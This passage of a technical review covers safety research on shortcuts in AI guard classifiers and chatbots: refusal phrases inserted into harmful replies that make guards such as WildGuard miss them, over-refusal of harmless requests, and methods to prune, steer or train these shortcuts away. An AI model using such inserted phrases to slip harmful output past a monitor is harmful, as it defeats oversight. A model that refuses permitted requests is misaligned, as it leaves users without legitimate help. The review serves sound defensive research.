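A serious weakness of these figures is that all three benchmarks consist only of harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score 100%, as would one that produced harmless nonsense, which is a real danger at this sparsity. Li and colleagues tested general ability separately and found it comparable to Wanda's at 50% sparsity on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. But they did not measure over-refusal, which increased with the other two safety methods.

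Their own control, which replaced the safety prompt with the general prompt "You are a helpful assistant", is more informative. At 50% sparsity, Qwen2-VL was about as safe with either prompt, giving safe answers to 100% of the requests in one benchmark with both, and to 99.8% and 99.4% in another. LLaVA was even safer with the general prompt. But the general prompt preserved less of Qwen2-VL's ordinary ability, as measured by its accuracy at reading text in images, which was 68.9% after pruning, compared with 81.4% with the safety prompt.

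Li and colleagues attribute the safety gain from the general prompt to lost capacity, and see the better accuracy with the safety prompt as evidence that their method finds the right weights. A more cautious reading is that much of the safety gain at this sparsity does not depend on finding safety-relevant weights. The safety prompt's clear benefit was preserving general ability. The evidence for the method is stronger at 20% sparsity, where the safety prompt gave safer models than the general one at about the same accuracy.

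The method also needs some safe behaviour to build on. It was applied to two chatbots without image input. Llama 2, which had extensive safety training, gave safe answers to 69.6% of harmful requests without any added prompt, and to 91.6% after half its weights were pruned. Vicuna, which is much less safe, gave safe answers to 13.0% with the safety prompt, and pruning lowered this to 8.2%.

An engineer who needs a smaller guard without the shortcut could combine the two kinds of pruning by deleting the few weights that support the shortcut and then compressing the rest with calibration data that include harmful replies. The second step changes the network that the first step was fitted to, so the engineer would then have to remeasure the shortcut and harm detection. Si and colleagues came closest to this with their 8-bit model, but they quantized first, pruned only 3%, and did not target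 a shortcut.

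## When the spurious cue is also a safety signal

Safety training can itself create shortcuts. A guard model may learn to treat every refusal as harmless, and a chatbot may learn to refuse requests that contain certain ordinary words. Removing these shortcuts must not stop the guard model from recognising refusals or the chatbot from refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have tried to remove them from guard models, chatbots and models that process images.

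### Inserting a refusal into a harmful reply

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards by adding one sentence to harmful replies and leaving the rest unchanged. They used three refusal phrases, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", and three control phrases, such as "The capital of France is Paris". They needed the controls because any extra sentence may affect a guard.

The failure rate is the share of all harmful replies that the guard flags at first but classifies as harmless after at least one of the three insertions. The table gives the rates for 282 harmful replies from WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix, with the phrase inserted at the start of each reply.

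| Guard | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
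| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies to begin with, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The classifier seems to respond to the meaning of the phrase rather than to single words. The fragment "fulfill your request" reversed no verdicts, "I apologize" reversed 7.1%, and the full apology reversed 37.7%.

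The ranking fits the label counts for WildGuardMix and GR-Train, which have almost no harmful refusals. Aegis2 may not contain more of them, but its developers added 5,200 synthetic harmless replies, many of which explain the danger or offer an alternative instead of simply refusing. This makes a refusal phrase a less dominant sign of a harmless reply. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the data caused the difference.

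For the two 8-billion-parameter guards with undisclosed data, refusal phrases caused only about two points more failures than the controls. Some guards did much worse when the phrase came at the end of the reply. On a second test set, Aegis2 Test, a refusal phrase at the end reversed Llama Guard 3 1B's verdict on 39.1% of the harmful replies, of which it had flagged only 48.7%. But the controls were tested only at the start of WildGuardTest replies, so any added ending may have caused some of these failures.

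Smaller guards generally relied on the shortcut more. Averaged over two datasets and three positions, the smaller guard's failure rate was higher by 6.3 points in the GuardReasoner family, 7.5 in Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 in Qwen3Guard. This is a concern for anyone who wants a small guard, but it isn't evidence about compression, because Feng and colleagues don't say how the smaller guards were made and didn't compare any guard with its own compressed copy. Meta's phone-sized guard was not among the nine guards they tested.

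### Learning which components to remove

To remove the shortcut, Feng and colleagues looked for a small set of attention heads and neurons that could reproduce the guard's mistakes. Their method, sparse complementary masking, has five steps:

1. Freeze the guard's weights and give every attention head and neuron a gate, which multiplies its output by 1 or 0. Each gate has one learned number t and is open if 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is above 0.5.
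2. Build two networks from the same weights. The retained network uses the gates m, and the complementary network uses 1 − m, so each head or neuron is active in exactly one of them.
3. Train the retained network's gates to reproduce the original guard's outputs on ordinary replies, half of them refusals. At the same time, train the complementary network to reproduce the guard's mistaken outputs on harmful replies with refusal phrases.
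4. Penalise the size of the complementary network.
5. Set the weights of every component in the complementary network to zero.

The objective in steps 3 and 4 is

L = 10 · L_retained(m) + L_shortcut(1 − m) + 10 · L_size

L_retained and L_shortcut are low when each network assigns high probability to its target outputs, and L_size is the average share of components assigned to the complementary network. Suppose that moving one attention head into that network would lower L_shortcut by 0.30, raise L_retained by 0.01 and raise L_size by 0.005. The total would change by 0.10 − 0.30 + 0.05 = −0.15, so training would tend to move the head. If L_retained rose by 0.03 instead, the total would increase by 0.05, and the head would stay. The objective therefore discourages moving components that the guard needs to reproduce its ordinary verdicts, including those it uses to recognise refusals.

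The usual training set had 150 ordinary replies and 300 harmful replies with phrases that had fooled the guard. For most guards, the retained network was never given any of these 300 replies paired with the correct verdict. The assumption is that removing the components that can reproduce the mistake will also remove the mistake. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so for this family the researchers compared two phrases inserted into the same reply, one that fooled the guard and one that didn't.

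This is a form of structured pruning, because an engineer could delete the zeroed heads and neurons. The masks zeroed between 0.7% and 8.6% of heads and neurons.

### What the repair kept and what it cost

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models because those models needed little repair. The average failure rate for phrases at the start of WildGuardTest replies fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The last column of the table is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

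| Guard | Components removed | Failure rate | False alarms on 1,406 harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 8.6% | 37.7% → 2.9% | 29 → 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 2.7% | 21.7% → 11.7% | 42 → 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 4.3% | 16.0% → 8.5% | 42 → 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 18.1% → 0.4% | 79 → 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 6.4% → 0.4% | 37 → 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.9% | 8.9% → 0.4% | 68 → 75 |
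| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.7% | 6.0% → 0.0% | 69 → 72 |

The repair also worked on a phrase position and a dataset that were not used to learn the masks. The average failure rate fell from 12.2% to 2.8% for phrases at the end of a reply, and from 17.0% to 4.0% for phrases at the start of a reply in the BeaverTails dataset. If success means cutting the effect by at least 75%, as in the earlier example, five of the seven guards pass on WildGuardTest. Failure rates for the other two, both GuardReasoner models, fell by less than half.

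The repaired guards raised more false alarms, which is easy to miss because the average F1 score for harm detection fell only from 75.3% to 75.0%. They also caught more harmful replies, 76.7% on average instead of 71.6%. For Llama Guard 3 1B, false alarms more than doubled. All the mistaken outputs that the complementary network learned to reproduce were "unharmful" verdicts, so a component that favours this verdict for any reply would also have helped it reproduce them. Removing such components makes a guard more likely to label replies "harmful", which also lowers the failure rate. In the Qwen3Guard models, false alarms barely changed, so the removal looks much more selective there.

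In WildGuard, the researchers had to mask both neurons and attention heads to get a low failure rate while still detecting harmful replies. Masking only neurons cut the failure rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30.1% of the harmful replies. Masking only attention heads kept detection intact but left the failure rate at 16.0%.

Five of the guards also separately classify whether a reply is a refusal. After the repair, their F1 scores for recognising refusals changed by at most 2.11 points. Recognition of genuine refusals fell most in WildGuard, from 98.0% to 93.1%.

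Feng and colleagues nevertheless claim only that the shortcut and refusal recognition are partially separable. Before the repair, inserting a phrase made WildGuard classify a harmful reply as a refusal in 33.3% of trials. Among the trials in which the phrase reversed the harm verdict, the figure was 61.6%. The two percentages would be equal if the errors were independent, and the second would be 100% if WildGuard reversed its harm verdict only when it classified the reply as a refusal. The results for the other four guards also fell between these two extremes.

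The repair reduced both errors. The share of harmful replies that at least one phrase caused to be mislabeled as refusals fell from 25.3% to 7.7% on average. This suggests that the errors share components, but the masks may have learned to remove both errors because the mistaken outputs used to train them often contained a false refusal verdict as well as a false harm verdict.

### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

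Chatbots can learn a similar shortcut from safety training, but this one makes them refuse harmless requests. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents also contains harmless wording about opening a cabinet and retrieving documents. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training a chatbot to refuse the whole request also teaches it to associate the harmless wording with refusal.

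Researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training requests to keep only their harmless parts, and called the results refusal triggers. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose safety behaviour had been removed, training it on a mix of refusals to the harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones. The refusal rate for the triggers rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. For looser rewrites that dropped several details, it rose from 2.0% to 45.4%. Over-refusal was therefore less common for requests that were less similar to the training requests, but it did not depend on their exact wording.

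The remedy is to train the chatbot to answer the triggers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a common fine-tuning dataset:

| Share of requests | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With answered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: harmless but risky-sounding (OR-Bench Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
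| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Not refused: harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The answered triggers clearly helped, but the comparison probably overstates how much. The Alpaca version was a weak competitor, because a chatbot that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has learned to refuse almost anything. Xue and colleagues also say that their method brings refusals below the original level, but in this experiment refusals rose on all five sets of harmless requests. They did fall below the original level on one harmless set in each of two other training setups.

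Training the chatbot to answer the triggers adds harmless requests worded like harmful ones, which the safety data lacked. This changes what the chatbot learns and deletes nothing from a trained network.

A chatbot can also learn to examine a request before deciding whether to answer it. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were harmful requests paired with a short explanation and a refusal. With explanations written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests in XSTest, compared with 64% when trained on the same data without explanations. Both versions complied with at most 1% of the harmful requests. This approach leaves the shortcut's components in place and relies on the model's reasoning to outweigh them.

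### One word in a question about an image

In models that read both images and text, the cue can be a question's opening word, such as "what" for safe questions and "share" for unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by rewriting questions to begin with one word or the other.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to refuse unsafe questions, after which it gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of them. When they rewrote each question once to begin with "what", the figure rose to 24.7%, and with three attempts per question it reached 55.0%. Paraphrases that did not begin with "what" had little effect. In the other direction, rewriting harmless questions to begin with "share" had an even larger effect, raising refusals from 4.5% to 91.8%.

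Their remedy is unlearning, which does not use refusals as training targets and so cannot teach the model to link an opening word to a refusal. They tried two methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for unsafe examples toward a random vector. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to move away from its original behaviour on unsafe examples. Both also train on ordinary questions to preserve general ability.

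| Training | Unsafe answers: original → "what", three attempts | Harmless questions refused: original → "share" | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.2% → 55.0% | 4.5% → 91.8% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% → 12.9% | 2.5% → 11.7% | 51.1% |
| RMU | 1.3% → 10.2% | 1.3% → 7.6% | 4.8% |

Both methods lower accuracy by about one point on a standard test of questions about images. RMU looks best in the first two columns because the model hardly refuses anything and instead gave irrelevant answers to 94.0% of the unsafe questions (last column). Its low over-refusal is therefore weak evidence that it can tell harmful questions from harmless ones.

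Whether this counts as selective removal depends on which safe behaviour was chosen at the start. RMU does fairly well at keeping the model from giving harmful information, but it does not make the model refuse harmful questions clearly. NPO gives better evidence that the spurious cue can be separated from the safety signal, because after NPO the model still refused half of the unsafe questions but only 11.7% of the harmless ones that began with "share".

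### Removing a false-refusal direction

A more surgical approach is to remove over-refusal from the activations of a trained chatbot. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, began with three groups of 128 requests: harmful ones, plainly harmless ones, and harmless ones that sound risky and tend to draw refusals. They computed two differences between average activations:

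v = average for harmful requests − average for plainly harmless requests

w = average for risky-sounding requests − average for plainly harmless requests

In the activations of Llama 2 7B, the true-refusal vector v represents proper refusals and the false-refusal vector w represents mistaken ones. Removing w raised the share of OR-Bench Hard requests the model answered from 14.8% to 100%. It also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, because w overlaps with v.

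The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap before removing anything. If v has length 1, the corrected vector is

w′ = w − λ(v · w)v

With λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to v. Suppose v is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8). Removing w by orthogonal projection would reduce a harmful request's reading along v from 1 to 0.64. The corrected vector is (0, 0.8), and removing its direction leaves the reading at 1. However, this edit removes w only partly. A risky-sounding request with activations (0.6, 0.8) keeps a reading of 0.6 along v, so the chatbot may still refuse it. The oblique projection described earlier would remove w completely but amplify other activations.

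The results for Llama 2 7B fit this account. After the corrected removal, the chatbot answered 65.6% of OR-Bench Hard instead of all of it, but compliance with harmful requests was only 3.1%. The same procedure helped all five models:

| Model | OR-Bench Hard answered | Harmful requests answered (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 5% → 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 3% → 5% |
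| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 5% → 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 4% → 6% |

General ability fell by at most about one percentage point. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so each percentage point in the last column is a single request. Wang and colleagues used WildGuard to judge whether the chatbots had complied, but WildGuard is the guard that refusal phrases fooled most often. If an edited chatbot apologised and then gave harmful instructions, WildGuard may have missed it.

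Lowering λ removes more false refusals but increases the risk of removing true ones. With λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8 it agreed to help but advised against it, and at 0.6 it gave full instructions. In Llama 2 13B, compliance with harmful requests stayed low even as λ fell, which suggests that its two vectors originally overlapped less.

### Where models encode harm and refusal

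These edits can work only if a chatbot has a signal of harm separate from its tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for one at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the markers that follow it, which prompt the chatbot to reply.

At the first point, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the chatbot would refuse a harmless request or accept a harmful one. At the second point, they grouped mainly by whether the chatbot would refuse. So when the chatbot refused a harmless request, it had often represented the request as harmless before refusing.

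Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. This alone is weak evidence that they represent different features, because directions taken from different tokens could differ for other reasons.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a word that chatbots use to refuse. In an ordinary conversation, adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a chatbot refuse. Here, adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

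This helps explain why Wang and colleagues could reduce false refusals without losing most of the true ones, and why Orgad and colleagues' pruned chatbots still recognised harmful requests. It also fits the results for the guards that lost much of the shortcut but still recognised refusals, although Zhao and colleagues studied chatbots, not guards. Refusal still depends partly on the judgment of harm, since adding the harmfulness direction in one layer made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests. Editing that judgment will therefore probably affect refusal, even though editing refusal may leave the judgment intact.

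The harmfulness representation can also be used to screen requests. Zhao and colleagues classified a request by whether its activations at the first point were closer to the average for harmful or for harmless requests. This method correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that three chatbots had refused, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3 8B. It was less reliable on harmful requests that the chatbots had accepted, classifying 55% to 94% of them correctly.

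### Over-refusal may not have a single direction

Other work suggests that a single false-refusal vector will not work in every case. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a dangerous question into French. The direction of over-refusal varied from task to task. In one middle layer, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction of proper refusal.

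Removing the general refusal direction reduced proper refusals from 68% to 20%, but reduced over-refusals by less. A separate edit for each task eliminated over-refusal and did less damage to proper refusals. The study covers only one model, but it implies that engineers should test a removal on kinds of request that were not used to define the vector. The vectors of Wang and colleagues only partly passed this test. For Llama 2 7B, they raised the share of requests answered by 51 points on OR-Bench Hard, but by 6 points on OKTest, a separate set of harmless requests.

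The choice of layer may matter too. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B at the last token. Harmful requests and risky-sounding harmless ones were visibly separated in layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. One would expect this if refusal dominates at the last token, though a two-dimensional plot may not show differences in other dimensions.

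Adding a refusal vector, which makes a chatbot more cautious, involves the same conflict. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that, in tests of Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary refusal vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut full answers to harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. A vector optimised for both aims raised full answers to 61.3% but lost most of the safety gain, with harmful requests succeeding 27.5% of the time. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering separates harmful from harmless requests best at intermediate strengths, and that the difference disappears as the strength increases.

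### From intact models to compressed ones

None of these studies tested its repair on both an intact model and a compressed copy. Feng and colleagues came closest to compression with masks that zero whole heads and neurons, but they chose the masks to suppress a shortcut and did not combine them with heavier pruning or quantization.

A repair made before compression may stop working afterwards. If pruning rotates refusal features as much as it rotated LLaVA's visual features, a false-refusal vector computed from the unpruned chatbot would point in the wrong direction after pruning and would no longer be at right angles to the true-refusal vector. Recomputing both vectors takes only a few hundred requests, so it makes sense to recompute them after compression. Learning a new mask takes up to a few hours on one large GPU.

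Compression can also change the behaviour that needs repair. When Dhoka and colleagues removed layers from Qwen2.5, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests less often. An engineer who then removed a false-refusal vector without measuring refusals again would be correcting overcaution that the pruning had already reduced, and could lose more refusals of harmful requests.

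## Training that makes the features easier to separate

The edits described so far start from a trained network whose features may already be entangled. A developer who still controls training can try to reduce the entanglement first. One way is to reserve part of the network for the feature that will later be deleted. Another is to train the network to rely less on spurious features, or to train it so that its safe behaviour does not depend on only a few neurons.

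### Choosing which weights an example changes

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The network makes a prediction (the forward pass), backpropagation uses the error to compute a gradient for each weight (the backward pass), and the optimizer adjusts the weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets the developer decide which part of the network each kind of example may change.

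Their method replaces an activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals a, so the prediction stays the same. If the mask m is 1, the weights that produced the activation learn from the example as usual. If m is 0, they learn nothing through that activation.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the bottom 16, and added a penalty on large activations. A separate decoder trained on the bottom half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation does not arise by itself, because the digits share features that let an ordinary autoencoder trained on only one group reconstruct the other with little error.

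The labels don't have to cover everything that belongs to the target. In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption, which is unrelated to absorption in sparse autoencoders.

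Absorption helps when a developer has labelled only some examples of an unwanted feature, but it is a risk when a related feature must be kept. Deleting the California dimension would probably also damage the model's stored information about Oregon, and a dimension reserved for misleading refusal phrases might absorb the features that detect genuine refusals.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They set aside a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target and treat the three kinds of training example differently:

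| Example | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Normal | Gradients of the general weights set to zero | Dedicated weights |
| Labelled as other | Dedicated weights set to zero | Normal | General weights |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

The first row prevents labelled target examples from changing the general weights. The second trains the network on ordinary text without the dedicated weights, so that it can work without them later. After training, the developer permanently sets the dedicated weights to zero.

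Unlabelled target examples could still teach the target to the general weights, but once the dedicated weights handle the target well, these examples mostly update the dedicated weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring gradient sizes in each part of the network.

SGTM masks the gradients of weights, whereas the original method masks the gradients of activations. Masking an activation's gradient also changes the gradients of all the weights before it, and still lets gradients from the target update some later weights. Shilov and colleagues attribute the original method's worse results to these two effects.

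One test compared SGTM with data filtering, which leaves labelled target examples out of the training data. The researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish stories lacked a label, SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, but the model also became somewhat worse at English.

In a larger test, SGTM removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model worse at biology than filtering did, but reaching that level with SGTM took about 6% more computation. Relearning biology to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology text after SGTM, the same as after strict filtering, but only 13 million after unlearning with RMU.

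Deleting the dedicated weights saves little memory, because they make up roughly 2% of the model when one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons are set aside in each layer.

Using SGTM to remove a guard's reliance on refusal phrases would be harder than using it to remove knowledge of biology. A biology article is a separate document, but a refusal phrase can appear in the same reply as harmful content, and the guard still has to recognise refusals. When the guard trains on refusals, a developer could route only errors in the *harm* verdict to the dedicated weights and let errors in the refusal verdict update the whole network. Deleting the dedicated weights would then remove most of what the guard had learned about harm from refusals. If every refusal has a label, though, it would be simpler to leave refusals out of the training for the harm verdict, so routing is more useful when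 many labels are missing.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to test whether entanglement itself makes removal more damaging. They trained six models that differed in how well they separated biology from everything else. Then, instead of deleting the dedicated weights, they applied ordinary unlearning methods, which did not use any information about how the models had been trained.

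All six models had 254 million parameters and learned from the same 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which 3.7% came from biology articles. Training used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of steps, depending on the model. More SGTM separated biology further from the other topics on all three measures of entanglement, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

The researchers then compared how much worse each model did on non-biology text when its biology loss had risen by 0.4. The last two columns compare the most separated models with the one trained without SGTM.

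| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to unrelated topics | Damage to related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, most of all on words the model predicts confidently | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | Pushes activations for biology toward a random vector | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularization | Moves the weights away from their old values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |

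The weighted gradient ascent result is the most convincing, because models with more separation did better on both kinds of topic. With weight divergence regularization, the differences are within the standard errors. RMU did so little damage to begin with that a fourfold reduction may hardly matter in practice, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as those with 60% or more.

The last column matters most for selective removal. The related topics were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, and none of the methods trained on these topics to protect them. Similarly, an engineer who has no examples of a safety-relevant feature that resembles the target can't train on it to protect it.

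The experiment is a better test than earlier ones, which varied the data or the unlearning method, but SGTM may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It probably also changed where the model stores biology knowledge, since it is designed to concentrate that knowledge in a few weights, and this alone could make the knowledge easier to remove. The study also seems to have trained only one model at each level of SGTM. Its standard errors come from repeating the unlearning, so they don't measure how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

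The study targeted knowledge of biology, which isn't a spurious feature, in uncompressed models. It supports reducing entanglement before a removal, but it doesn't show how much this would help when pruning a shortcut.

### Reserving a dimension for deletion

Sparse Concept Anchoring comes closer to pruning, because it prepares a dimension that an engineer can later remove. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on small autoencoders. Each autoencoder takes a colour as three numbers (its amounts of red, green and blue), encodes it as a vector z of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1, and reconstructs the colour from z.

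To reserve the first dimension for red, they add two kinds of penalty to the training loss:

- **Attraction**, 1 − z · v, applies only to examples labelled "red". Here v is the direction (1, 0, 0, …), so the penalty is smallest when z points exactly that way.
- **Repulsion**, which includes the term z₁², applies to all examples and pushes them out of the first dimension.

Repulsion is stronger early in training, to clear the dimension, and attraction is stronger later, to move red into it. Another penalty keeps the vectors for different colours from clustering.

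The table gives the increase in reconstruction error after deleting the weights into and out of the first dimension. If the autoencoder output a random colour for "red", the expected error would be about 0.33.

| Colour | Attraction only | Attraction and repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting red also destroyed cyan when training used attraction alone, but not when it added repulsion. The autoencoder trained without repulsion had probably put red and cyan, which are opposite colours, at opposite ends of one axis, like features A and B in the autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues. Removing only the positive half of the axis spared cyan even without repulsion, as expected of a nonlinear edit to two opposite features.

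Fraser and Wielopolski note that removing the dimension, which makes the network smaller, has the same effect as setting its weights to zero. This is structured pruning of a single chosen feature with almost no damage to anything else, though only in a very small network.

Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label "red". This may understate how many labels the method needs on more varied data, because the training data contained just 512 colours, each appearing about 188 times, and only colours close to red had much chance of getting the label. Language is far more varied, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labels.

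The table also shows a favourable case, because the researchers trained 60 networks for each design and reported the most selective one among those with the best tradeoffs. Across all 60, deletion was less consistent than the gentler edit. The researchers had to adjust the strength of the penalties by hand during training, and found no fixed setting that worked well.

### Large learning rates

A developer who doesn't know which spurious feature to target cannot reserve a dimension for it. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is much simpler and doesn't require that knowledge. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with a range of learning rates.

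Most of their datasets contained an artificial shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its label in 97.5% of the training images but is unrelated to it in the test images. They measured prunability as the share of test accuracy that a network keeps after structured pruning, averaged over sparsities from 0% to 90%. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the learning rates they tried.

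| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 68.3% to 91.5% | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Double MNIST (a second, brighter digit as shortcut) | ResNet50 | 42.0% to 95.7% | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| MNIST-CIFAR (a digit beside an object) | ResNet18 | 26.2% to 47.5% | 0.31 to 0.74 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 35.2% to 35.4% | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| CelebA (worst-group accuracy) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% to 48.2% | 0.34 to 0.61 |

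Accuracy and prunability generally both rose with the learning rate, although the rate that is best for one may not be best for the other. The fully connected network hardly changed on MNIST-CIFAR, so the size of the benefit depends on the architecture. The researchers excluded rates so large that training failed.

Their explanation is that networks tend to learn simple shortcuts first, so early on they get the examples that fit the shortcut right and the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, which makes it more confident in both its correct and its mistaken predictions. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, then falls toward zero on the correct predictions but keeps growing on the mistaken ones.

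Suppose a network with two possible answers is trained on data with one exception for every 39 examples that fit the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST. If the network scores the shortcut's answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 on each example that fits and 2.13 on the exception, so the exception accounts for 30% of the total loss. If all the scores triple, the losses become 0.0025 and 6.0, and the exception accounts for 98%. Training then mostly corrects the exception, which pushes the network away from the shortcut.

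Across several datasets, the networks with the highest share of loss from exceptions at some point in training also had the highest test accuracy. This fits the explanation, although Barsbey and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the training dynamics.

If the explanation is right, a large learning rate helps only if the training data contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals, so no learning rate could increase their share of the loss.

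Other settings can have similar effects. On Colored MNIST, training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights gave 90.3% accuracy and a prunability of 0.86. Combining a large learning rate with a penalty on squared weights gave highest values of 94.3% and 0.87.

This study is one of the few to test spurious features and compression together, but it did not include a safety-relevant feature. The larger learning rate made the networks rely less on the shortcut before any pruning took place, and the study did not use pruning to remove it.

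### Distillation as removal

Distillation can remove a feature if the student learns only the behaviour visible in the teacher's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a model that had never learned that ability. It soon behaved like the model it imitated, but a little fine-tuning brought the ability back. When they instead trained a randomly initialized student on the outputs of a model whose ability they had suppressed, the student learned the visible behaviour without the hidden ability.

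Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so a second version of the method reduces the amount needed. It suppresses the ability, adds noise to a copy of the model, and trains the noisy copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. More noise makes the removal harder to undo but requires more training to repair the copy. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. This took 60% to 80% of the compute used for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

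*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. A teacher model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequences that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student still acquired the trait, unless it and the teacher came from different base models. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

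The two findings are compatible because the students started from different weights. The students that acquired hidden traits began as copies of the model the researchers had used to make the teacher. A student with random weights shares no starting point with its teacher, and adding noise to a copy weakens the connection.

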